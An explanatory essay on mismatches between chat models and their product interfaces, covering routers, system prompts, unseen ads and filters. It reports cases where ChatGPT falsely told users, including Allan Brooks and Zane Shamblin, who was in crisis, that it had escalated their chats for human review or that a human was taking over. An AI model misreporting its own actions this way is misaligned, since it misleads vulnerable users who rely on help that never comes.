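# When a language model and its product interface disagree about what the user has been told

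## How a chat product speaks to its user through two channels

A chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude gives its user information through two channels, the text of the replies and the interface. A language model writes the replies. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The interface is everything the product shows or offers apart from the model's words, including the label naming the selected model, the warning below the text box, banners, buttons and settings. The product software, ordinary code that sits between the model and the user, draws the interface and decides what text the model receives.

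The model often has no access to what the interface displays, though users naturally take the two for one speaker. If a banner announces that a chat is temporary, a user who asks how long the company will keep it expects the answer to take the banner into account. But the model works only from its training and its context, which is the text and other input that the product software supplies for each reply. It may therefore deny what the interface shows, or promise a service that the company does not offer, as fluently as it writes everything else. Researchers who study aircraft cockpits and cars have worked for decades on a closely related problem, which they call mode confusion.

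### One message, step by step

Suppose a user opens ChatGPT, leaves the model menu on "Instant", attaches a report and asks for a summary. The menu label is already a statement about the product, but it doesn't identify a single model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for organisations, describes Instant as fast responses for everyday work and adds that the underlying model can change. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol as the model behind Instant when the user has selected GPT-6, but GPT-5.6 Luna for people on the Free and Go plans.

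The label also doesn't reliably show whether the model is using reasoning, which is intermediate text it writes before its answer. According to one OpenAI page, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the user has Instant selected, and this may use up the user's reasoning allowance without changing the label. But according to OpenAI's page listing the models, ChatGPT stays on Instant for Plus and Pro users even when requests are complex, and typing "think harder" does not change the level. The two pages contradict each other unless they describe different plans or different weeks.

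A user's message goes first to the product software, where a router decides which model will answer and may override the user's choice. OpenAI (2025) described a router that sends messages showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even when the user has picked a model without reasoning. The model that receives such a message isn't automatically told that a router sent it. Anthropic redirects some queries meant for its Claude Fable models to the less capable Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Opus 5 only that this is "possible". Opus 5 can therefore explain the redirection, but it can't tell from that passage whether the current question was redirected.

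Next the software assembles the context, starting with the system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that the user does not normally see. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 contains the model's name, a list of Anthropic's products, the date after which the model's training is unreliable, and the names of several settings, including web search and memory drawn from past chats. It does not include how this user has set them. Anthropic instructs the model to answer questions about message limits, prices and how to do things in the app by saying that it doesn't know and pointing to the support site.

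The model receives more than the published prompt. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 could recite rules for ending an abusive conversation, though its published prompt did not contain them. When asked where the rules came from, the model replied that the software adds further blocks of text for memory, search, files and other tools, depending on what the user has enabled. This is plausible, and it would let a product pass some settings to the model after all. But the explanation comes from the model itself, and Anthropic does not publish the blocks.

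The earlier messages and the new one follow the system prompt, each tagged with its origin. The application always sets that tag, never the model, as OpenAI (2024) explained in an account of its message format. When a classifier fires or some other condition holds, Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of the user's message, so the model reads text there that the user did not write. Files can also be missing from the context. If the report in our example failed to upload, the model receives the request to summarise it but not the report. Anthropic warns Claude in its prompt that a message implying a file is present does not prove that one is.

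If the model needs a web search or a saved file, it writes a request, and the product software runs the tool and returns the result as more context. The user may see only a progress label. The model's only information about the outcome is what the software returns.

The finished text may still have to pass a separate classifier that can block it, cut it off or replace it. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The software then draws the result on the screen, where the boundary between the channels is becoming harder to see. With GPT-6, a feature named Intelligent UI mixes text, visuals and interactive elements in a single response, and users have no obvious way to tell which parts the model wrote and which the software supplied.

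### Three records of the same exchange

By the end there are three records of what happened: what the user saw, what the model received, and what the product did. In our example, if several things went wrong at once, they might look like this.

| | On the user's screen | In the model's context | What the product did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The label "Instant" | The name of the model now answering | Sent the message to a reasoning model |
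| The report | A file icon | A request to summarise, no file | Rejected the file as too large |
| Memory | A switch in the "off" position | A sentence listing memory among the settings | Stored nothing |
| The reply | One paragraph and a notice | The three paragraphs the model wrote | Cut the reply after the first paragraph |

The two channels can disagree because the parts behind them can change independently. The label is in the interface code, the system prompt is a document that someone edits by hand or by script, and the router and filter follow their own rules. Anthropic had to revise the Opus 5 prompt between 30 October and 9 November 2026 because Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced Fable 5.1, which left the prompt's list of current models out of date. Without that edit, Opus 5 would have kept presenting the old list as current while the menu showed the new one.

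The disagreements differ in who can notice them. Sometimes the interface shows something the model has no record of, such as an advertisement beside the reply. The user can see it, and so can at least doubt the model's denial. It is worse when the model says the product has done or will do something that it does not do, such as save a file or pass a complaint to a member of staff, because the user cannot check this at the time and the interface may show nothing to contradict it. Sometimes the product alters or removes text after the model has written it, which leaves both the user and the model with incomplete information. The user reads a reply that the model did not write, and the model's next context may contain either the original or the altered version, depending on how the software stores the conversation. A user who asks "why did you stop?" may be asking about a break that does not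 appear in the model's input.

### Modes, and who can be wrong about them

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's manner of behaviour. A machine with several parts has a mode for each, and its full status is the list of all of them. A mode error is an action that would suit one mode but is carried out while the machine is in another. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, took the name from text editors with separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who meant to insert the word "edit" but typed it in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Such errors come from mode confusion, the mistaken belief that the system is in one mode when it is in another. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives a household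 example. Someone watching a film presses mute on a universal remote control when the telephone rings, but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode and "mute" is a command for the television. The remote has no display and its buttons look the same in every mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode they last selected.

The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently from one mode to the next. Andre and Degani add a test for designers. A person should be able to predict what the machine will do next from the display alone, without remembering what it did before. An Instant label that stays the same whether or not the product has added reasoning fails that test, although the result is usually just a slower answer and some lost allowance.

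In a chat product, unlike with the remote control, the model can also be wrong about the mode, and the user is likely to ask it. A viewer who presses a dead mute button at least finds out that something is wrong, but a user who asks whether memory is off may get a confident "yes" from a model that cannot see the setting.

### Errors between the user, the interface and the model

Most testing of chatbots looks for false statements. Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh (2025), in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*, argue that this misses what they call contextualization errors, where the chatbot wrongly assumes what the user wants and gives an answer that may be true but does not fit. They trace these errors to four sources, including ambiguous wording ("What is a bank?") and missing information in an otherwise explicit request, as when someone gives x + y = 36 and asks for z. Another source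 is unstated expectations. A request for a picture of America's founding fathers could come from a student who wants historical accuracy or from a writer planning a creative retelling.

The fourth source, output ambiguity, lies in the chatbot, not the prompt. A chatbot can give the same response to different requests, or different responses to the same request. Hopkins and colleagues imagine two customers who ask a service bot about refunds. One is unhappy but polite and the other is just curious about the procedure. Both end up in the same loop of questions and answers, though the unhappy one should probably have reached a human. Length limits in the interface can cut off key information. Safety filters can steer different requests towards the same stock reply, so that a person seeking a refund for a BB gun gets a generic answer because of the product's name. Hopkins and colleagues conclude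 from this that evaluators should test the whole path from user through interface to model, including how the interface's design affects the way people interpret errors.

The paper is a proposal and reports no measurements. Its recommendation applies well to products whose two channels disagree, but its definition of contextualization error does not quite cover them. Hopkins and colleagues hold that if user and model resolve an ambiguity in the same way, no such error occurs. But a user and a model can understand the question "is this chat being saved?" in the same way and the answer can still be wrong, because the fact is held in the product software and never entered the context. Three of their four sources concern what the user left out, whereas here the product left out information that a better prompt would not reliably supply.

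### Why the model answers anyway

A model that lacks the facts about its product tends to answer anyway because of its training. The text it learned from contains many help pages, reviews and conversations about software, and in most of them a question about a setting is followed by an answer. A model that continues such text will describe what is typical of similar products. It might say, for example, that a deleted chat disappears after a certain period or that a support team reviews reports. The answer may be right if the product is typical.

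*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence for this, although its questions were not about products. It tested five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on factual questions after removing the thing each question was about. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were less accurate than their answers to complete questions, and the wording did not warn the reader. A model asked about the state of a product is in a similar position when its context does not contain that state, but the experiment did not test that case, and the large commercial products run on other models.

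A more direct test is to ask models who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer while researchers were trying to extract their system prompts. OpenAI was the most common false answer, given by five models, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic with four each. The paper links the pattern to how prominent these companies are in training data. *STEMMA* (2026) found that wrong answers under adversarial questioning also leaned towards Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. We would expect this if models default to the most familiar examples when they lack information about their own origin. But that does not explain why Baidu's ERNIE claimed to come from "OpenCore AI", which is not a well-known name.

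Newer models can do much better on this question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its exact model name. So claiming another product's identity is not a permanent habit of language models. But a model's maker is an unusually easy fact to teach, since it is the same in every conversation.

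Facts that change after training are harder to handle. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 under US export controls and restored it on 1 July, too late for the training data of Claude Opus 5. The company therefore put the dates in the system prompt and instructed the model not to deny that the suspension happened, which Willison (2026) reads as a guard against wrong answers about the episode. This works because the notice is true for every user. But whether memory is on, whether the upload succeeded and which model the router picked can differ between users at the same moment, and between messages from the same user. The model depends on the product software to report these facts in the context. Where the software does not, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives only a general rule that the model should say it doesn't know when it has no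 real basis for a fact.

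## Advertisements that ChatGPT cannot see

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The company's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that by default ChatGPT "can't see the ads shown to you". OpenAI withholds this information on purpose, whereas models often lack facts about their product because nobody arranged to supply them.

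Users have many chances to ask about an ad that the model has no record of. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* described a 500-question test early in the US rollout in which about one in five new conversations produced an ad. Search Engine Journal reported that in July the firm SE Ranking ran 50,006 shopping and other commercial prompts and got an ad on 26% of them.

### How an ad reaches the screen

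The product software first decides whether a conversation may carry an ad. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI excludes Temporary Chats, users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and conversations near sensitive topics such as personal health or politics.

A system separate from the chat model then looks for candidate ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) and retrieves ads with nearby embeddings. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model tracks the user's intent across several messages and runs the auction. ChatGPT therefore has a language model that handles both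 the conversation and the ads, but a different model writes the reply.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* tells advertisers that the auction is "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual version of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest result wins, and the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up. Suppose a hotel bids $4 a click with a score of 0.5, and an airline bids $3 with a score of 0.9. The airline wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 a click. OpenAI's formula may differ.

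The winning ad appears below the reply with a "Sponsored" label. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* includes screenshots from May 2026. One shows a Volkswagen ad under an answer about the best self-driving cars. A line beneath the ad states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a link leads to an explanation. Another shows a Hilton ad under an answer about Washington, without such a link. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. The ad disappears when the image is finished, so the user may ask about an ad that is no longer on the screen.

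Even if the model had a list of the ads that the system sent, the list would not show which ones the user saw. For *Ads in ChatGPT*, the data company cloro examined 3.25 million responses that came with an ad, comparing the data sent to the browser with the rendered page. It found that no ad appeared in about 13% of them.

The ads system can use the current conversation, including the model's replies, but the model receives nothing about the ad unless the user opens the ad's menu and selects "Ask ChatGPT", which shares that one ad with the model. An ad consists of a name, logo, headline, description, image and landing page, and OpenAI does not specify on its help page which of these the model gets. This matters if the user asks about cancellation fees, for example, because those are probably on the landing page.

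Later chats can draw on a conversation about a shared ad if the user has turned on "reference chat history". But ChatGPT's memory does not record when a user clicks, hides or reports an ad. ChatGPT can therefore discuss one ad in detail and have no record of another, because the user clicked on the second ad itself instead of "Ask ChatGPT".

### A wrong answer about missing ads

Within days of the launch, a reporter at the trade publication AdExchanger asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing. ChatGPT answered that the reporter was using a web browser and that ads ran only on mobile, and it included a chart with the explanation. According to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the explanation was entirely untrue. The company was also showing ads on desktop, but the test included only some eligible users at that point.

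Letting the model see ads would not have prevented this error, because there was no ad to see. The model got a general rule wrong. The rule was the same for every user, and OpenAI could have put the correct version in the system prompt without revealing any advertiser. The model could not have determined why this reporter saw no ad, only listed the possible reasons. The account may have been outside the test, or the conversation may not have suited any ad. We also can't infer from a single exchange how often ChatGPT gave such answers.

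Some evidence of what OpenAI tells the model about ads comes from Mintlify's *GPT-5.3 Instant*, a documentation-site page that summarises a ChatGPT system prompt dated 4 March 2026. According to the summary, the prompt states that ads may appear as separately labelled interface elements on the Free and Go plans, and that the model does not see their content unless someone provides it. The prompt also covers privacy, the option to hide ads, and the claim that ads do not influence answers. OpenAI did not publish this text, and the page's short verbatim excerpt omits the passage about ads, so the exact wording is uncertain.

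The summary also gives August 2025 as the end of the model's training data, months before ChatGPT had ads. The prompt bars the model from searching the web for questions about ChatGPT itself. If the summary is accurate, the model could not check OpenAI's help page when a user asked about ads, so the prompt was its only up-to-date source apart from what the user said.

### The Target prompt and the line in the page source

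An earlier episode shows how hard it can be to establish whether there is an ad at all. In December 2025, before the test began, paying users saw a message in ChatGPT that read "Shop for home and groceries. Connect Target". The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising* reported that Nick Turley, who manages the ChatGPT product, wrote that there were no live tests for ads and that the screenshots were "either not real or not ads". But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, agreed that anything that feels like an ad needs care, conceded that "we fell short", and announced that the company had turned the suggestions off. According to Startup Daily's *Now you’re hallucinating*, OpenAI explained that these were recommendations for apps that work inside ChatGPT.

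Turley's statement may have been correct in the sense that Target had not bought the placement. But a user who sees a retailer's name and an invitation to shop has good reason to call it an ad. If that user had asked the model about it, the answer "there are no ads on your plan" would have been unhelpful, even if it was accurate under OpenAI's definition.

The other episode concerns a line of code that the consultant Glenn Gabe found in the page source of some ChatGPT responses. The line referred to answering the user's query "using the following additional context of ads shown to the user". Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Prepares ChatGPT Code To Allow Ads?* (2026) described it on 2 February, a week before the launch. The site reproduced the finding on the free plan with a question about car insurance, but no ad appeared.

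Read literally, the line describes a model that writes its reply with the ads in its context, which is the opposite of OpenAI's stated design. It proves that somebody had written software with a place for ads in the input to some reply, but not that any ad was ever put there or that the chat model received the line. Gabe was apparently on a paid plan that was not going to carry ads, which suggests that the software attached the text whether or not there were ads to show. The wording would also suit "Ask ChatGPT", where the model is supposed to answer with an ad in view. It is a guess that the line was written for that feature, but this would reconcile it with the help page. Adegbola, in *OpenAI quietly lays groundwork for ads in ChatGPT*, correctly took the line as a sign that a launch was near, but expected ads inside the replies, which is not what OpenAI launched.

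### What withholding the ads protects

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), promised "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT could prioritize sponsored content as part of ad strategy* reported that OpenAI staff had discussed the alternative of giving sponsored content priority inside answers.

Leaving ads out of the context is a good way to keep part of this promise, because anything in the context can affect the reply. A Hilton ad might influence the model to recommend Hilton more often, or to avoid the name so as not to seem biased. An instruction to ignore the ad might work most of the time, but OpenAI would have to keep measuring whether it did.

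A company could still favour its advertisers through training or general instructions in the system prompt, without the model seeing an ad. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers in this way. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it also promised further transparency when it changes the model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through such messages. A system message passage on how ChatGPT should discuss OpenAI's advertising is arguably a significant change, which is a reason for OpenAI to publish it.

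The design can also make independent answers look paid for. In the rare cases where ChatGPT received ads from two advertisers and displayed one, cloro found the displayed brand in the answer's text 61% of the time, against 4% for the other brand. When the answer named exactly one of the two, that advertiser's ad appeared in 43 of 45 cases. cloro interprets this to mean that the answer comes first and the software then picks the ad that matches it. That interpretation fits OpenAI's description of its systems, but the same pattern would appear if the ads had shaped the answers. A better test would be to ask the same questions from free accounts with ads on and off, and compare how often the answers name each advertiser.

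Whatever the cause, the user sees a recommendation for a brand with an ad for it underneath. The user might reasonably ask whether the brand paid for the recommendation, and a model with no information about ads in ChatGPT may reply that there aren't any.

### Telling the model that ads exist

OpenAI can avoid that reply without giving up independence by telling the model that ads may appear and that it cannot see them. The table gives the best answer each design allows to questions that users are likely to ask. These answers are not measured behaviour.

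| The user asks | Model told nothing about ads | Model told that ads may appear unseen | Model given every ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is that hotel offer an ad?" | Guesses, and may deny that ads exist | Explains the "Sponsored" label and "Ask ChatGPT" | Identifies the ad, if it was displayed |
| "Why don't I get any ads?" | Invents a reason | Lists the general conditions, without choosing one | The same |
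| "Did Hilton pay for this recommendation?" | Denies it without grounds | Reports that no ad was in its context | Cannot rule out the ad's influence |
| "Does this offer have hidden fees?" | May not realise that the offer is an ad | Asks the user to share the ad | Answers from the text of the ad |

The middle course does better than silence on every question, and better than full access on the third. The user has to click on the first and last, which seems a small inconvenience. According to Mintlify's summary, OpenAI had adopted something close to this approach by March.

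The prompt's wording matters, though. If it asserts that ads do not influence the answers, the model will repeat this to users as if it had checked. The model can truthfully report only that its context contains no ad and that OpenAI says the two systems are separate. A flat rule that paid plans have no ads would also be a problem, because the model would have told a Plus subscriber in December that the Target message was not an ad, which is roughly what Turley said. The model would do better to say that it can't see the screen and ask what the message looks like.

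The general facts about ads also have to be kept up to date. In February, OpenAI wrote that when several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant one first. The current help page lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors. The February post still rules out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", although OpenAI has since changed its ad policies, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. A system prompt written from that post would give the model outdated rules.

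OpenAI could also tell the model whether an ad appeared below its last reply, without naming the advertiser. The model could then answer "is that an ad?" with more confidence and would still have no brand to favour. Because of the gap that cloro measured, that information would have to come from the software that draws the page rather than the auction.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. After clicking an ad, a user can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. If the agent says delivery is free, the user may later return to ChatGPT and ask why "you" promised free delivery. A model given information only about labelled ads below its replies would have no way to interpret the question, so it will need a separate explanation of Sponsored Agents.

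## Promises of human review that the product could not keep

Users can check what ChatGPT tells them about an ad by looking at the screen, but nothing there shows whether OpenAI's staff are reviewing a conversation. In three cases from 2025, ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, reportedly told people in severe distress that a human would review their conversation or step in. One of them, Allan Brooks, came out of his crisis after about three weeks. The other two, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking, died by suicide.

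Brooks and the families of the two men are suing OpenAI as part of a coordinated proceeding in California. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the proceeding from the plaintiffs' side. Much of what follows comes from such documents, which support some points far better than others.

| | What ChatGPT told the user | What the product did | What the user relied on | How firm the evidence is |
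|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, May 2025 | It had escalated the conversation for human review | Started no review at the model's request | A report that would reach OpenAI's safety staff | Established by the transcript and by OpenAI's confirmation |
| Shamblin, July 2025 | A human was taking over | Kept sending ChatGPT's replies | Unknown; he had questioned an earlier message of this kind | Wording established by the transcript; lack of any handoff feature alleged |
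| Enneking, August 2025 | Specific, imminent plans would lead to intervention | Alerted nobody | The rule itself, which he followed on the day he died | Alleged |

### Allan Brooks and the report to OpenAI

Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms. The exchange grew to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He escaped the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that his discoveries were real at close to zero.

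Brooks then confronted ChatGPT and asked it to report itself, and it replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". His amended complaint, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc.*, quotes further exchanges. In one, ChatGPT told him that his expressions of distress had automatically raised a moderation flag and that it had also raised one manually. When Brooks demanded proof, ChatGPT named the teams that would receive the reports, classed the case as a "high-severity incident" and listed the types of harm involved. These details came from the same model that had made the claim, so they were not independent evidence, as a case number in the interface or an email from OpenAI would have been.

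Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the chats in full. After four years at the company, he knew that ChatGPT did not have this ability, but it insisted so firmly that he began to wonder whether it had gained the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. An ordinary user could hardly have worked this out from the conversation when even a specialist had to ask the company.

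According to Futurism, Adler also pointed out that ChatGPT cannot detect whether a chat has been flagged automatically. Its claim to have escalated the chat manually was therefore false, and it had no basis for saying that an automatic flag had been raised. OpenAI does run automated classifiers, so one might have flagged the conversation. The bot may only have filled in missing information with a typical escalation procedure, although Nolan writes that it was lying.

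Brooks wanted the report to reach OpenAI so that the company could fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users. He also emailed OpenAI's support address and offered full transcripts. After several emails, he got an answer from a person, who conceded that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". But Adler found the support team's responses largely generic or misdirected, including advice on personalisation settings. Support did not pass the case to the company's Trust and Safety team, so the escalation that ChatGPT had described as complete did not happen through support either. A less persistent user might have relied on ChatGPT's assurance and never written to OpenAI.

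At one point Brooks's lawyers treat the model's words as the company's. ChatGPT had listed the episode's effects on him, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies, and the lawyers argue that this indicates OpenAI was aware of his condition. But the model could have compiled that list from its context and its stored memories of him. The list proves that the information was in OpenAI's systems, not that any employee had seen it or that any other part of the product had responded to it.

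An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. The statement does not address the invented reports.

### The classifiers that detected over-validation

Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The complaint includes a chart covering one conversation, in which ChatGPT sent more than 200 messages. The classifiers flagged 83.2% of those messages for over-validation (excessive approval of what the user had written), 85.9% for unwavering agreement, and 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique.

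Adler told Nolan he had concluded that OpenAI could detect the over-validation but "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". A classifier only produces a score. To help a user, other software has to act on that score, for example by showing a notice, changing the model's instructions or sending the conversation to a member of staff. If OpenAI had connected the classifier to such software, ChatGPT's claim about an automatic flag might have been true.

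There is better evidence that the classifiers could detect the problem than about what OpenAI did with them. Adler ran them after the chats took place, and he had left the company months before Brooks's crisis, so his results cannot show whether OpenAI was running them on these chats in May. Brooks's lawyers leave this open, arguing that the safeguards either failed or were never deployed for conversations of this kind.

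The chart also has no comparison with ordinary conversations. GPT-4o was known for flattery, and OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made it "noticeably more sycophantic". If the classifiers flag a large share of friendly, harmless chats, a single flag would do little to help choose which chats a human should read. A run of 200 messages flagged at these rates might still stand out, but Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations, and OpenAI would need to know how many other users had similar scores before relying on those scores.

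### Zane Shamblin and the announced handoff

Shamblin was 23 and had just completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University. For *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT for CNN, and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. They report that in early July 2025 he wrote to ChatGPT about not wanting to exist. It replied that it was "letting a human take over from here", someone trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, it answered that it could not do so itself, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

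ChatGPT sent the message again on 25 July, the night he died. His parents' lawyers attached the transcript to their amended complaint, *Christopher “Kirk” Shamblin and Alicia Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc*. After he had made clear that his death was imminent, ChatGPT announced the handoff five times in two minutes. Only one of the five messages included 988, the number people can call or text to reach the US suicide and crisis lifeline. It was the first time ChatGPT had offered the lifeline that night, about four and a half hours into the conversation. No human joined, and ChatGPT's next reply did not mention help.

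It seems more likely that the model wrote the message than that the product software inserted a fixed notice. CNN calls the message a safety feature, ChatGPT said that it appears automatically, and the core sentences are the same each time, as they would be in a stored text. However, the punctuation varies, one copy is in bold, and most of the text is in the lower-case style that the model used with Shamblin throughout. If the model did write the message, perhaps because it had learned this wording for emergencies, ChatGPT was wrong twice, first when it promised a human and again when it attributed its own sentence to the product. It is also possible that the software triggered the message and the model worded it.

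The lawyers don't settle the matter, calling the handoff a "complete fiction" in one passage and a "broken pop-up message" in another. They cite ChatGPT's admission in early July to show that no such function existed. This is weak evidence, because a model that wrongly announces a handoff could also be wrong about whether the product has one. The transcript is more persuasive, since nobody took over after any of the five announcements.

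We can't know how Shamblin understood the message that night. He had questioned it three weeks earlier and received a retraction, so he may have disregarded it. But the false promise took the place of help that ChatGPT could have offered. Four of the five messages told him to "hang tight" without giving a number to contact, and a user who had never questioned the promise would have had good reason to wait.

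OpenAI told Kuznia and colleagues that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the court filings. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI did not explain the handoff message in this statement.

### Joshua Enneking and the rule he was allegedly given

Enneking was 26 and lived in Florida. He had asked ChatGPT which messages would lead to human review, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others* in the Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. ChatGPT allegedly answered that it would alert the authorities if a user shared "imminent plans" with "specifics".

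On the day he died in August 2025, he gave ChatGPT such details over several hours. Tech Justice Law, which represents his mother, alleges that he was doing exactly what ChatGPT had indicated would bring someone to save him. Nobody came, and Florida's attorney general, who is also suing OpenAI, has stated that the company never alerted the authorities.

The accounts differ on what ChatGPT promised. Daily Citizen describes human review and an alert to the authorities, while Tech Justice Law describes an escalation for police intervention. The Express Tribune reports only that the user asked whether his plan would be reported to the police. Human review and contacting the police are different, since a reviewer at OpenAI could read a conversation without calling anyone. The court will need to know the exact wording and how long before his death the user received it to judge how far he relied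 on it.

If the allegation is accurate, this is the most serious of the three errors. Brooks was asking ChatGPT to pass on a complaint about something that had already happened, whereas Enneking asked how to get a person's attention and followed the rule it gave him when his life depended on the answer. The same false rule could also do harm in the opposite way, because someone who feared a police visit might hide how much danger they were in.

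OpenAI's statement to CNN came in November 2025, the month in which Enneking's mother sued, and it does not mention the alleged promise.

### The human review OpenAI did have

Tech Justice Law's claim that "there was no human review system" is too broad, because OpenAI described one in an August 2025 statement that Techdirt quotes. When the company detected users planning to harm others, it routed their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The reviewers could ban accounts, and if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to law enforcement. The company said it was not currently referring self-harm cases.

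By that description, none of the three conversations was the kind that OpenAI sent to its reviewers. Brooks was reporting the product's behaviour, and Shamblin and Enneking were in danger themselves. The answer Enneking allegedly received resembles the policy on threats to others in its emphasis on imminent harm, but it is wrong for a person at risk of suicide. The model could have produced it without information about OpenAI's policy, since therapists commonly tell clients that they may break confidentiality if there is serious and imminent danger.

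People disagree about whether OpenAI should build the service that ChatGPT described. Techdirt objects that lawsuits of this kind push companies towards more surveillance of private conversations and more reports to the police. The families want more intervention, and the Shamblins are asking the court to make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide automatically and to require OpenAI to notify emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Under either policy, OpenAI could stop the false promises by making sure that the model describes the arrangements that exist.

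### Crisis features after the three cases

By November 2025, according to Kuznia and colleagues, OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun to redirect sensitive conversations to safer models, and added break reminders and parental controls. In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that parents receive alerts only in "limited situations", and only if they and the child have voluntarily linked their accounts.

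Florida presents this as a defect, but it also affects what the model can truthfully tell a teenager who asks whether their parents will find out. The answer depends on whether the accounts are linked and which situations OpenAI thinks call for an alert. A general statement that ChatGPT can notify parents would mislead any child whose account is not linked. The same applies to a trusted contact, someone a user chooses in advance for the product to notify in a crisis. The model needs information about whether the user has chosen one and what would trigger a notification.

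Outsiders know ChatGPT's system prompt only from unofficial copies, so they can't easily verify whether OpenAI gives the model any of this information. The dispute over escalation has continued. KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* reports on a later lawsuit in which a Canadian mother alleges that ChatGPT failed to flag her daughter's suicidal conversations for human review. OpenAI faced 18 similar lawsuits by then.

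According to Futurism, one of Adler's main recommendations is that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do. Much of this would require no new safety feature. OpenAI could tell the model, in every conversation, that it cannot start a human review or see whether anything has been flagged. With that information and the address of a support team prepared to handle his report, the model could have answered Brooks honestly.

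It is harder to decide whether the model should be told that a particular conversation has been flagged. When a user may be planning violence, OpenAI has a reason to keep this from the model, because a user who learned of the flag from it could keep rewording a message until the flag disappeared. The model can still truthfully answer that it does not know.

A person at risk of suicide needs more than accurate information about the product. Under the August 2025 policy, "Nobody will be alerted" is true of the police, but on its own it could leave someone feeling abandoned. Enneking needed a reply that clearly told him not to wait for ChatGPT to send help and urged him to call or text 988, call the emergency services or reach someone nearby straight away. He needed ChatGPT to repeat this for as long as he kept writing.

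## Routers and filters that change the answer without telling the model

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages about distressing subjects to a different model from the one the user had selected. It wanted those users to get more careful replies, but the interface did little to reveal the switch, and users could not reliably find out by asking the model. A filter that stops a reply halfway creates a similar problem, because the model may later read its own unfinished text with no sign that it was cut off.

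### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

OpenAI had introduced its router a month earlier, with GPT-5. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system". Users saw one name, but according to VentureBeat, the router assigned each message to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano or pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions.

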